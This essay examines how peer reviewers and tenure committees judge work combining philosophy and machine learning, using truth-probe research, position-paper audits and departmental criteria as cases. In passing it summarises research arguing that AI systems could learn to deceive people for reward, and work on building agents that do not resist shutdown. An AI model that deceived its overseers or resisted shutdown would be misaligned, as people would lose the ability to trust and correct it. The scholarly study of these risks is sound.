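| Novelty | a method, result or dataset that nobody has reported | an argument, distinction or objection that nobody has published |
| Rigour | fair baselines, repeated runs, tests on new kinds of data | defined terms, valid steps, answers to the best objections |
| Evidence | measurements, preferably on several models | examples and counterexamples, with experiments as support for a premise |
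| Earlier work | competing methods, mostly recent | rival positions, sometimes decades old |

A paper that spans both fields may be new only in how it combines them. Suppose a philosopher shows that a familiar theory of representation rules out a popular way of interpreting probe results. A philosophy referee may correctly say that the theory is old, and a machine-learning reviewer may correctly say that the paper has no new method.

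Reviewers in the two fields also differ on whether authors must define their terms. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 influential papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Machine-learning reviewers evidently accept this, perhaps because preferences are easy to collect and train on. A philosophy referee would probably ask for a definition on the first page, but might not object to an experiment on a single model, which a machine-learning reviewer would consider weak evidence.

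### Reviewing the critique of truth probes

The argument that truth probes do not establish belief is a good test case because its authors combined experiments with philosophy. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on Meta's LLaMA 30b, using Azaria and Mitchell's collections of true and false statements about subjects such as animals, companies and scientific facts. The probes did well on subjects they had not been trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

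| Test statements | Probe accuracy, across three layers |
|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% |
| Negated facts, after training on plain statements about other subjects | 37–41% |
| Negated facts, after adding the plain facts and negated statements about companies to the training data | 53–60% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50 per cent. One would expect a score of 37 per cent from a probe that often ignored the "not". Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

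They also tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It pairs each statement with its negation, and the probe assigns the two a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the average of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the lower probability is close to 0. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes satisfied both conditions but were only 50 to 57 per cent accurate, and 50 is the lowest possible score on this test. The probes had learned to spot negation. In two of the three layers, they gave affirmative sentences an average probability of about 0.97 or more and negated ones less than 0.04, whether or not the sentences were true.

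The rest of the case is philosophical. For any property *P*, the probability that a statement is true and has *P*, plus the probability that it is false or lacks *P*, equals 1. A probe that tracks "true and commonly believed" can therefore be just as consistent as one that tracks truth. More consistency checks would rule out some properties but could not single out truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann also imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts come entirely from the uncle's advice, but they are not his beliefs, because the uncle buys shares based on his own predictions. A probe might likewise extract accurate probabilities that the model never uses. Jacqueline Harding proposed the requirement that a system use a representation, and also requires that the representation carry information about the property it represents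 and be capable of misrepresenting it.

#### A nine-page conference version

The preprint runs to about nineteen pages before the references, so a conference version would have to lose half of it. The introduction to how language models work could go, as could the reply to critics who deny that models have beliefs. Reviewers would then want more experiments in the space that remained:

- Results from several models, since LLaMA 30b may be unusual.
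- The average and spread over repeated runs. For the labelled probes, Levinstein and Herrmann reported the best of ten for each dataset and layer.
- Other logical combinations, such as "and" and "or", in addition to negation.
- An intervention that changes the activations a probe reads, to see whether the model's output changes.
- A better probe, or at least a training set that solves the problem.

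The request for an intervention would be fair, because Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a belief has to be used but do not test whether the model uses the patterns their probes found. Marks and Tegmark later ran interventions of this kind. The request for a better probe would be less fair, because part of the argument is that no probe trained this way can reliably isolate truth.

To meet more of these requests, the authors would have to cut more of the philosophy. They might end up with a solid paper showing that two probing methods generalise badly, with a paragraph on belief at the end. A machine-learning reviewer could assess all of it, but it would no longer be hybrid work.

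#### The journal version

A philosophy referee would first ask what the authors mean by belief and why a system that predicts text should have any. The preprint addresses these questions only after the experiments, as does the authors' forum post *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. *Still no lie detector for language models*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, instead opens with the arguments against beliefs in language models and then, in the authors' words, moves "from the armchair to the desk chair".

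Levinstein and Herrmann also added philosophical literature. The journal version discusses functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of the role it plays, and accuracy-first epistemology, which derives norms for belief from the aim of accuracy. It cites recent work on whether a language model's words refer to anything. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan had argued that a system must be able to update a belief in light of evidence for it to count as a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann disagree, and add that models can update anyway, with lasting changes in training and temporary ones within a conversation.

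The machine learning improved too. The paper reported results for linear probes, the simplest kind, which could not distinguish affirmative from negated sentences once the activations were normalised. These probes still found patterns that met the training conditions but had nothing to do with truth.

It is unclear whether referees had any part in these changes, because *Philosophical Studies* does not publish its reports and Levinstein and Herrmann do not explain the revisions. They credit Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, with the observation about linear probes. They also thank several readers not thanked in the preprint, including Shanahan and the epistemologist Julia Staffel. Informal readers may have given the paper review from both fields, which no single journal could be sure of arranging.

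A demanding referee would still have found two gaps. The uncle example suggests that use is necessary for belief, but does not show how much use is enough. The authors also argue that tracking truth could help a model predict text, which makes belief a real possibility but does not show that any model has it. Their four criteria for belief-like states address the first gap and appear in a 2025 article in *Minds and Machines*, according to the University of Illinois' *Recent Publications*.

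Both reviewers could check the argument about probabilities that add up to 1, and both would take the negation results seriously, but they would disagree about what the paper had achieved. The machine-learning reviewer would think it had found a flaw that better training data might fix, while the philosopher would see that flaw as an example of a more general mistake about belief.

### How some hybrid papers fared

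The clearest complaint about a machine-learning conference concerns *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, which Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann first posted in August 2022. The paper argues that a future system with general intelligence, if trained like today's models, could learn to deceive people for reward and could pursue goals its developers never intended.

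ICML rejected the paper in 2023. Ngo's account of the rejection appears in a hostile forum thread, *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper, whines on twitter*. He said he and his coauthors learned that ICML allowed position papers, but that the paper's main concerns were too "speculative" and it was "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work". ICLR accepted it for 2024, and Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) still call it a position paper in the abstract.

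If Ngo quoted the reviews fairly, the reviewers objected to the kind of paper as well as to its argument, which would support the premise about reviewers. But "speculative" is also a reasonable description of predictions about systems that did not yet exist. ICML had no track for position papers until the following year, so its reviewers were applying criteria written for technical results.

Luck may explain the different verdicts. In 2021, the NeurIPS organisers gave 882 submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on about 23 per cent of them. Each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted. In any subject, it is common for one conference to reject a paper and the next to accept it.

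#### Philosophy with something to measure

Other hybrid papers did well at machine-learning venues, including in main tracks. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) appeared as a three-page abstract at a conference on autonomous agents. A longer version, *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023), appeared in the NeurIPS main track later that year. It defines deception using the philosophical literature, states the definition in the mathematics of games, and reports experiments on language models. NeurIPS selected it as a spotlight, a category reserved for a minority of accepted papers.

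*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, by Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman, addresses moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when one gives some credence to several moral theories. The 2020 version offered a formal framework for the problem, and the version published at ICML in 2021 proposes two training methods. Ecoffet and Lehman may have had other reasons for the change, but it gave machine-learning reviewers something they knew how to judge.

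*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), whose reviewers judge whether a paper's claims are supported and whether some readers would want to know them, has published at least two papers of this kind. Four computer scientists and a philosopher at the University of North Carolina wrote one of them, *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024). Model editing means changing particular facts that a trained model has learned, and they point out that this amounts to revising beliefs, a problem philosophers have failed to solve for decades. They also built a dataset in which the correct revision is the one an idealised reasoner would make, so that other researchers can measure how far a model falls short.

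Elliott Thornley published his work on shutdown in both fields. His argument that it is hard to build agents that let people switch them off appeared in *Philosophical Studies*. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) then tested a possible solution in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They rewarded simple agents for pursuing goals effectively while choosing at random between shorter and longer runs. The theory was that an agent with no preference about how long it runs has no reason to resist shutdown. The agents learned to do both in small grid worlds, and TMLR published the paper in 2025.

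Dividing the work this way spares reviewers from judging what they do not understand. It suits a research programme with several parts, but Levinstein and Herrmann could not have divided their work as easily, because their experiments matter most if the reader accepts their view of belief, and that view is more persuasive once the probes have failed.

These successes show that machine-learning reviewers do not automatically reject philosophy. But in every case, the authors turned a philosophical idea into a definition, a dataset or a training method. There is no public record of the papers that authors abandoned when they could not or would not do this.

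#### Machine-learning authors in a philosophy journal

Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues went in the other direction, publishing in *Philosophical Studies* a critique of preference-based alignment that they had worked on for almost two years. They posted a preprint on 30 August 2024 and revised it on 6 November, three days before the journal published the article. An institutional archive at MIT files the article under electrical engineering and computer science, so at least one computer science department has it on record.

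The referees accepted a long critical review with a research agenda attached, which would have puzzled most conference reviewers. The authors' training does not seem to have counted against them. But the article appeared in the special issue on AI safety, and an unsolicited manuscript by computer scientists might have been harder to get accepted. Philosophers seldom publish their referees' reports or publicly discuss a rejection, so there is much less evidence about philosophy referees than about machine-learning reviewers.

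### An audit of 191 position papers

In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, Yang, Li and Liu (August 2026) examined a larger sample, made up of 95 position papers from NeurIPS and 96 from ICML. They included every submission with a public text and at least one complete review. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, classify each paper three times and kept the majority label. When a person classified papers by type of claim without seeing the model's labels, the two matched 81 per cent of the time.

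| Main claim | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Change an existing practice ("reformist") | 143 | 74.9% |
| Take up a new direction ("normative") | 33 | 17.3% |
| Describe the state of the field | 11 | 5.8% |
| Predict where the field is going | 4 | 2.1% |

A paper counts as "normative" here if it proposes a research direction that the field is not pursuing, whether or not it concerns ethics. A moral philosophy paper that criticised how developers collect preferences would count as "reformist" instead. The 17.3 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how much philosophy the tracks attract.

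Yang and colleagues also scored papers from 0 to 5 on how closely they tied their argument to something concrete, such as a dataset, a benchmark or a proposed experiment. This score had almost no correlation with reviewers' ratings (0.04 overall, and about as small within each conference).

Reviewers on these tracks do not seem to mark papers down for relying on argument alone. The model found no concrete support in 24 papers, and reviewers gave these an average of 6.5 out of 10, slightly above the averages for papers built on a measurement (6.4) or a criticism of a benchmark (6.0). Half of the 24 were accepted, compared with 59 per cent of the whole sample, but with so few papers that difference could easily be chance.

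This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, the sample leaves out papers that authors withdrew or chairs rejected without review, and it includes all 40 papers that NeurIPS accepted but only 55 of the 456 it rejected after review. If the missing papers had low ratings and many of them relied on argument alone, the sample would hide a penalty for relying on argument alone. Second, the score is unreliable, because a second language model's scores matched the first's on only half the papers. Random errors in a score tend to make a real correlation look smaller, although Yang and colleagues think the unreliability cannot have affected the result.

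Only one of the 191 papers stated what observation would undermine its position, although the classifier found that readers could infer a testable claim from every paper. ICML now requires positions to be falsifiable, but reviewers evidently did not expect authors in 2025 to spell out a test, which might reassure a philosopher. Yang and colleagues want each paper to include a sentence naming the evidence that would count against its position. For a claim about what belief is, that evidence could be a counterexample.

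Yang and colleagues offer several explanations for the lack of papers proposing new directions. They conjecture that junior researchers avoid such papers because hiring and tenure committees may treat them as speculation, but they present no evidence about committees. They also suggest that overworked reviewers prefer narrow claims they can check. Their own data give little support to this, since papers proposing new directions had almost the same average rating as papers proposing reforms (6.29 and 6.24).

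Poor reviewing can look like hostility to a subject. In 2025 about 35 per cent of reviewers for the NeurIPS position track were unresponsive, and authors could not reply in writing to the others. In *What's Next on the Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2025), the organisers explained that replies mostly clear up misunderstandings about experiments, which the track was not evaluating. But reviewers can misunderstand arguments too. A reviewer who took "current probes do not detect beliefs" to mean "models have no beliefs" could have rejected a paper for a claim it never made, and its authors could only have reported the mistake in a survey.

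Researchers who submit ordinary technical papers complain about reviewers too. In a prize-winning 2025 paper listed in ICML's *Oral 1B Positions*, Jaeho Kim, Yunseok Lee and Seulki Lee describe a crisis of review at conferences with more than 10,000 submissions and argue that authors should rate their reviewers. Careless reviews of a philosopher's paper may therefore reflect this general problem rather than the paper's field.

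### Peer review of mixed and novel work in other sciences

In 2025 Sidney Xiang, Daniel Romero and Misha Teplitskiy published an analysis of about 129,000 submissions to 62 science and engineering journals, which suggests how big a penalty to expect for mixing fields. Journals were more likely to accept papers that cited work from a wide range of fields, and less likely to accept papers whose titles and abstracts spanned several fields. A typical increase in either kind of mixture went with a difference of about one percentage point in the acceptance rate.

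That pattern fits hybrid work fairly well. A probing paper that cites some philosophy of mind looks well researched, but a paper about both probes and belief is harder to categorize. Still, a one-point penalty is tiny compared with the disagreement between the two NeurIPS committees. The study doesn't cover philosophy journals, whose referees might react more strongly.

Novelty by itself seems to help papers get into journals. Teplitskiy and colleagues had earlier studied submissions to two biology journals and 47 physics journals, measuring novelty by how unusual a paper's combinations of cited journals were. The most novel fifth had an acceptance rate 6.5 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth. But conventionality made a bigger difference. The fifth of papers whose typical citations were most conventional had an acceptance rate 16.3 points higher than the least conventional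 fifth. Editors seem to like an unusual idea in a familiar setting, which is what Ward and colleagues submitted to NeurIPS.

Grant reviewers seem less generous to interdisciplinary work. Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua found in 2016 that, among more than 18,000 proposals to the Australian Research Council, more interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to be funded. They could not fully separate a bias against interdisciplinary research from differences in quality.

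Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned 142 researchers to evaluate 15 medical research proposals, so that every proposal had some evaluators who knew its subject well and some who did not. The evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because experts see more of the problems.

If the same is true of hybrid papers, each reviewer will be hardest on the half in their own field. A machine-learning reviewer may accept with little scrutiny an argument about belief that a philosopher would criticize severely, then reject the paper for testing only one model. The review would look like prejudice against philosophy, even though the reviewer had barely judged the philosophy.

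### The case for strict standards

Reviewers have good reasons to hold hybrid papers to the ordinary standards of their field. Acceptance helps readers who cannot judge a paper themselves only if reviewers have checked the paper. If a machine-learning conference accepts an argument about belief because it sounds interesting, the decision gives readers no evidence that the argument is sound. Hybrid papers also carry the risk that the philosopher will trust the experiments, the engineer will trust the philosophy, and nobody will check whether the experiments support the philosophical claims.

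The history of truth probes supports strict reviewing by both fields. Azaria and Mitchell titled their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". Researchers exposed one problem by asking whether the probe works on new kinds of sentences, a standard machine-learning question, and another by asking whether the model uses this information, a standard philosophical one. Reviewers from either field would have improved the paper by insisting on their usual questions.

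Strict standards may also produce better hybrid work. An author who has to define an idea precisely enough to test it may discover that the idea was vague. Hase and colleagues criticized model editing and also built a dataset, which is more useful to other researchers than the criticisms alone would have been. Authors who think their paper deserves different treatment often want reviewers to relax the standard it fails.

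Asking for a new result is also practical because it quickly limits the number of speculative essays reviewers have to assess. Such essays take little effort to write and a lot to review, and language models have made them even easier to write. Reviewers who have to assess dozens of them outside their competence will do it badly. A researcher whose argument fits neither field can still publish it online, where people who understand it can respond.

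Philosophers make a similar case for themselves. The sociologist Michèle Lamont interviewed members of American funding panels for *How Professors Think* (2009). She found that panellists from other fields saw philosophy as a problem case and complained that philosophers thought only philosophers could judge philosophy. This attitude can be arrogant, but philosophers may have some sympathy with it if they have seen engineers oversimplify a concept like belief by defining it in one sentence.

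The principle that reviewers should certify only what they can check is a good argument against lowering standards for papers that combine machine learning and philosophy, but it does not justify applying one field's standards to the other's claims. Adding a fourth benchmark would not test an argument about what belief requires, nor would more discussion of functionalism test a probe. The principle supports giving these papers reviewers from both fields, even if that makes acceptance harder.

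### Reviewers who know philosophy

Williams and colleagues, who argue for philosophy's role in mechanistic interpretability, recommend that machine-learning venues keep position-paper tracks and give them editors and reviewers with philosophical expertise. They also recommend interdisciplinary journals and exchange sessions at each field's conferences. These changes would not require reviewers to favour philosophy.

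A sceptical reviewer might object that armchair theorising leads nowhere. Defenders of philosophical work on machine learning reply that many philosophers now work closely with experiments, and some replicate interpretability studies themselves. They accept that machine-learning researchers can do some of the philosophy on their own, but think that doing it well takes training and knowledge of the literature, without which researchers may spend time rediscovering old distinctions.

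A good example is research on introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal states. Early studies measured only whether the reports were accurate. The philosopher Robert Long pointed out that a model can learn a good deal about systems like itself from its training data, without introspecting. Long and a group of interpretability researchers then tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model, trained on the first one's outputs, can predict it. If it does, the first model has some access to itself that the second lacks.

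Later, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald distinguished noticing that something has interfered with one's internal state from knowing what the interference contained. They argued that an experiment by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic had shown only the noticing. A philosopher reviewing the early studies could have asked for Long's control before publication, which would have made a round of papers unnecessary. The example suggests that reviewers let weak claims through, though it does not prove that they rejected good philosophical work.

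Such reviewers will be hard to find. Machine-learning conferences ask reviewers to declare their expertise, and ICML has them bid for the papers they want, so a philosophical submission may go to reviewers who chose it for its title. An editor could do better by giving each reviewer a separate task. For the critique of truth probes, one reviewer would check the experiments, another would check the account of belief, and both would say whether the experiments are relevant to that account.

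Another proposal would move some of the criticism out of conference papers. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, a position paper at a 2026 language-technology conference, calls for a platform where researchers continuously review interpretability work and post critiques, replications and negative results that do not fit in papers. Levinstein and Herrmann could have posted their negation test there within days, and Marks and Tegmark could have replied on the same page with their new datasets, but Levinstein and Herrmann's argument about belief would still have needed reviewers who could judge it.

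If Boudreau and colleagues' finding applies here, philosophers will judge the philosophy in a paper more harshly than the engineers they replace as reviewers. An author who mainly wants an interdisciplinary paper accepted might therefore do better with two machine-learning reviewers than with one from each field.

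## How hiring and tenure committees count publications

According to the argument from missing credit, hiring and tenure committees discount publications from outside their own field. This is easier to check than the claim about reviewers because departments publish their criteria, but committee members still have considerable discretion in applying them.

### How a case is decided

Tenure is a permanent academic post. American universities usually decide on it in an assistant professor's sixth year, and those who fail have to leave. At Northeastern University, a case goes through these steps:

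1. The candidate submits a dossier on their research, teaching and service.
2. A committee from the candidate's department chooses outside experts, who write confidential letters about the research. The candidate can suggest up to half of the names the committee considers.
3. The committee, which has at least three tenured professors, evaluates the whole dossier and makes a recommendation.
4. In some colleges, a committee drawn from several departments reviews the case. The dean then writes a separate evaluation.
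5. The provost, the university's chief academic officer, decides whether to recommend tenure, and the trustees vote.

Review procedures vary. Under Saint Louis University's *Rank and Tenure Procedures and Criteria* (2026), the chair of the philosophy department requests six outside letters and needs at least four. The tenured philosophers then vote by secret ballot, without the chair.

As a case moves up through the university, the people judging it know less about the research. The University of Kansas's *Promotion and Tenure Procedures, Department of Philosophy* explains that a weak recommendation usually fails and also damages the credibility of the department's later ones. The department therefore wants evidence that non-philosophers can understand. A department in this position might discount a NeurIPS paper that its own members admire if they expect historians and chemists on the college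 committee to ask why a philosopher is publishing there.

Hiring involves fewer stages and less paperwork than tenure review. A committee uses CVs, letters and work samples to narrow a long list of applicants to a few, whom it interviews before the department votes.

### What computer science departments count

Computer scientists once had a similar problem, because universities expected them to publish in journals. *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, a 1999 memo from the Computing Research Association (CRA), argued that counting only journal articles ignored significant evidence, since computer scientists preferred conferences. The CRA represents nearly 300 North American departments, laboratories and companies.

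The CRA's current advice, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), calls rigorously reviewed conferences the field's primary venue, "on par with or preferred to journals". According to Swarthmore College's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*, the department sends this advice to the college's tenure committee with each dossier. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Justification of CS Unit Criteria* quotes the 1999 memo and similar statements to defend the computer scientists' own rules.

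*Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) tells committees to judge the quality and impact of research instead of counting papers. It treats a venue's reputation as useful but not decisive evidence. It counts new theoretical insights and frameworks as contributions, which could cover a conceptual position paper, but it does not mention position papers or forum posts. It discusses preprints at some length, noting that a preprint can have more citations than the reviewed version, but that people can also use unreviewed preprints to pad a record.

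Neither document tells computer scientists to discount philosophy journals. Amato and colleagues want departments to treat the kinds of output other disciplines value as full contributions where appropriate. They concede that interdisciplinary researchers still have trouble at tenure review, partly because they may not be prominent in any single discipline.

Some computer science departments have rules that a philosophy article could satisfy. At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs (2025), a refereed paper counts as "significant" if its venue is among the top 20 in one of Google Scholar's computing or engineering categories, or if Google gives the venue an h-index of at least 20, meaning it has published at least 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. A well-cited philosophy journal could pass the h-index test. The computer science department at Saint Louis University (2017) ranks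 selective conference proceedings, journals and edited books equally. A committee could still decide that an article on belief has nothing to do with computer science, but the venue rules would not require it to.

### What philosophy departments count

Criteria for philosophers mostly concern articles and books. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs' *Criteria, Standards and Evidence for Reappointment, Promotion and Tenure* (2025) calls for at least six publications in peer-reviewed journals or edited books, plus two other kinds of evidence of an active research programme. It refers candidates to a list of philosophy journals on PhilPapers, which it describes as incomplete. It does not mention conference proceedings.

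At Kansas, philosophers typically need six substantial, refereed, philosophical articles or the equivalent. Most of a candidate's publications should be in venues that "the philosophical community" generally regards highly. Read literally, this rule means that an extra machine-learning paper can hurt a candidate. Someone with four articles in respected philosophy journals and three NeurIPS papers has a majority in highly regarded venues, but a fourth NeurIPS paper would reduce that majority to half. A sensible committee would not apply the rule that way, and philosophers might come to regard NeurIPS highly too.

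Two other universities have narrower wording. California State University, Northridge's *Tenure Track Personnel Criteria, Policies, and Procedures* (2024), which covers philosophers, gives significant weight only to peer-reviewed work in recognised presses and journals. The University of Maine expects the holder of a philosophy post in its honours college to publish three refereed articles "within the discipline of Philosophy".

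Hamilton College counts peer-reviewed conference papers, along with books and journal articles, among the strongest evidence a philosopher can offer. Wesleyan University requires work to be "philosophically significant" and lets the department judge that with advice from outside experts. This could help an author whose argument appeared at ICML, but it could also let a hostile department discount the paper.

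Most of these philosophers seem to have overlooked proceedings rather than rejected them. The philosophers at Saint Louis University classify conference presentations and papers under review as "unpublished efforts", which may count for less. A philosopher who thinks of conferences as places for talks may put a NeurIPS paper in that group, even though it is a publication.

### How many publications candidates have

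Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, published figures on this in *Publishing, Teaching, and the Philosophy Job Market* in April 2026. They come from a 2025 survey by Academic Philosophy Data Analysis, which he co-directs.

| Career stage | Mean publications | Median | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current student | 1.26 | 0 | 165 |
| At graduation | 2.01 | 1 | 296 |
| At first permanent post | 5.45 | 4 | 255 |

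The median is more informative than the mean because a few people reported dozens of publications. Graduates who went on to permanent academic posts had a median of two publications at graduation, compared with one for those in temporary academic posts and none for those who left academia. The number of publications at graduation has not risen significantly since 2014.

The survey question covered "peer-reviewed or invited publications (articles, chapters, or equivalent works)". Respondents had to decide for themselves whether a conference paper was equivalent, and an invited chapter counted as much as an article in a leading journal. A philosopher therefore cannot use the figures to work out how much a NeurIPS paper helps.

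LaCroix reads the data as a sign that more publications are better, but one commenter pointed out that the post does not really show this. Students from the doctoral programmes with the best job placement often average only one to three articles at graduation. LaCroix suggests that prestige may make up for having fewer publications. Kenny Easwaran replied that publications could still help students within each programme, even if comparing programmes hides the effect.

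Brian Weatherson, who has hired people with no publications for ordinary tenure-track posts, said that beyond a modest number of publications he cares about quality. But a department that advertises for any area of philosophy and gets more than 500 applications almost inevitably filters them by criteria such as whether the applicant has published anything. In a specialised search, the committee can read the work. So an applicant with only conference papers is most at risk of being filtered out in an open search, where someone has to decide quickly whether a paper whose title begins with "Position:" counts as a publication. One good philosophy article would remove much of that risk.

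Weatherson also thinks a student of cognitive science with no publications, not even joint ones, would have a much harder time getting hired than an ethicist with none. Hiring committees may also expect publications from a philosopher who runs experiments on language models.

### Six authors on one paper

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher of machine learning, was third of six authors on a NeurIPS paper in 2023, according to Creel's CV. Connor Toups was first and Percy Liang last, so a computer scientist would probably take Toups for the main author, Liang for the senior researcher and Creel for a substantial contributor. That would be a mistake in some subfields, such as theory, where papers list authors alphabetically, as Amato and colleagues explain.

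Author order shows at best how much each person contributed, but not which parts. The third author of a hybrid paper might have written the entire philosophical argument or run half of the experiments. A philosopher used to single-author articles may not know which position carries the most credit.

Departments differ in how they credit co-authored work. Arizona State University (2020) assesses philosophers' co-authored work by the same standards as single-authored work. Philosophers at Saint Louis University must explain what they contributed and provide evidence. One arts unit at the University of Waterloo asks for a percentage or a description of each person's contribution. Computer scientists at Lafayette College (2024) must also describe their contributions to joint work, though the college encourages collaboration.

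Two six-author papers would count as a third of an article if a committee divided credit equally among coauthors, but they could count as two articles if it considered only their quality. None of these departments requires equal division, but a committee member with many dossiers to read might divide credit this way informally. Amato and colleagues recommend contribution statements for interdisciplinary work, and a philosopher would benefit from writing one even if nobody asks for it.

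### One record under both sets of rules

Suppose a candidate for tenure has the following publications:

- Two papers in the NeurIPS main track, each with six authors. The candidate is first on one and third on the other.
- An ICML position paper with three authors, the candidate first.
- A *Philosophical Studies* article with one co-author.
- A non-archival workshop paper, written alone.
- A widely cited forum post, also written alone.

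The table applies four departments' stated criteria. "Unclear" means that the criteria do not settle the matter.

| | Colorado Springs, philosophy | Saint Louis, philosophy | Hamilton, philosophy | Colorado Springs, computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two NeurIPS papers | unclear | unclear | 2 | 2 |
| ICML position paper | unclear | unclear | 1 | 1 |
| *Philosophical Studies* article | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 if the journal's h-index is at least 20 |
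| Workshop paper | supporting evidence | may carry less weight | lesser evidence | unclear |
| Forum post | unclear | possible credit for public impact | lesser evidence | unclear |
| **Clear count** | **1 of 6** | **1 of 5–7** | **4, no fixed target** | **3 or 4** |

The philosophers at Colorado Springs could count the NeurIPS and ICML proceedings as edited books, since both are peer-reviewed collections. That would raise the count from one to four, but the requirement is six. The difference between one and four would matter more for someone applying for a first permanent job. In LaCroix's survey, new graduates had a median of one publication, and philosophers getting permanent posts had a median of four.

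The forum post might earn credit in philosophy. Saint Louis University gives weight to non-academic writing that applies philosophy creatively to public discourse, depending on its impact. A post that changed how engineers test for belief might qualify, although alignment researchers are a small audience. Computer scientists at Colorado Springs consider "other papers" as well as journal and conference papers, but the candidate would first have to persuade them that a forum post is a paper. They also accept citations as evidence of significance.

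Philosophy and computer science departments would still count publications separately for a candidate with a joint appointment. At Kansas, joint appointees prepare one set of materials, which each department evaluates on its own. If Colorado Springs did the same, the computer scientists would count three or four significant papers, and the philosophers would count one of the six they require. Even if the philosophers halved their requirement to three, the candidate would be two articles short.

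### What the letter-writers decide

Where the criteria are unclear, outside experts can settle how much a publication counts. They can explain that NeurIPS selects papers competitively, that the third author supplied the central argument, or that everyone who works on the question has read a forum post. They can also say that the work is clever engineering with little philosophical interest. Colorado Springs asks for only three outside letters, so one sceptic could seriously weaken a candidate's case.

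Finding good letter-writers is harder for a hybrid candidate. The chair at Saint Louis University should avoid choosing letter-writers who have co-authored work with the candidate in the past five years. If no co-author appears twice, this rule excludes thirteen people for the hypothetical candidate above: ten from the NeurIPS papers, two from the position paper and one from the journal article. It would exclude nobody for a philosopher with six solo articles. Many of the thirteen would be among the few people who understand both halves of the hybrid candidate's work.

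Letter-writers at Saint Louis also usually hold a higher academic rank than the candidate, which is awkward if the best judge works at a company. Amato and colleagues urge universities to accept at least some letters from industry and government laboratories. Kansas allows reviewers from related disciplines who hold an equivalent professional position, so its philosophers could ask a senior interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind for a letter.

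### Evidence for a discount

*Why I Don't Defend Professional Philosophy*, a blog post by a former philosopher who now does research on responsible AI, argues that philosophers have an incentive to begin with an established philosophical tradition, because work led by a practical problem could look "too specialized" or "not philosophical" to those judging their tenure case. Responsible AI researchers usually begin with a particular harm or an opaque algorithm.

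Committees would be giving less credit because of the kind of work, so publishing it in a philosophy journal would not solve the problem. This would affect some alignment research more than the rest. An article on how a particular company should choose a chatbot's values might look like policy advice, whereas one on whether models have beliefs addresses a problem philosophers already recognise.

The post describes no actual tenure case, and its author has wider objections to academic philosophy, including the field's treatment of race and gender. It is still useful testimony about incentives, because young philosophers who believe that problem-led work will hurt them may avoid it without any committee having rejected it.

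### Three successful careers

Seth Lazar has published in leading philosophy journals, including *Noûs* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, and co-wrote ICML position papers in 2024 and 2025. In 2023 he and Jake Stone presented a paper on predictive justice at FAccT under the non-archival option, and *Noûs* published it the next year. Lazar was already known for his work on the ethics of war and became a full professor at the Australian National University in 2020, before the ICML papers appeared. In 2025 he became a full professor at Johns Hopkins, in a school of government and policy. His career shows that an established philosopher can publish in both fields, but doing so may be too risky for a junior one.

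Raphaël Millière is an associate professor of philosophy at Oxford. He won an American Philosophical Association prize for early-career researchers with an article on alignment in *Philosophical Studies*, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Associate Professor Raphaël Millière awarded APA AI2050 Prize for Early Career Researchers*. The article argues that training can leave models with conflicting norms, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which bad actors can exploit. The selection committee praised its "detailed knowledge about language model training", so at least some philosophers give credit for technical competence. Because the article appeared in a philosophy journal, the prize doesn't show how they would have judged it in the NeurIPS proceedings.

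Creel is a better test, since she published two papers at NeurIPS before she had tenure. She joined Northeastern in 2022 as an assistant professor of philosophy and computer science, and would normally have been considered for tenure there in her sixth year, 2027–28. Leiter Reports (2026) recorded her move to Michigan, and the University of Michigan's *Summary of Personnel Actions* (2026) lists her as an associate professor from August 2026, with tenure in philosophy and without tenure in cognitive science. Her NeurIPS papers evidently did not prevent her from getting tenure in philosophy.

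Creel's CV also includes a solo article in *Philosophy of Science*, an article in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* with one co-author, and two early-career prizes, so we can't tell whether the NeurIPS papers helped her get the Michigan job. The department had also expressed special interest in people working between the philosophy of AI and cognitive science in *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its notice for a post starting on the same date. Departments that advertise for such work are the least likely to discount it.

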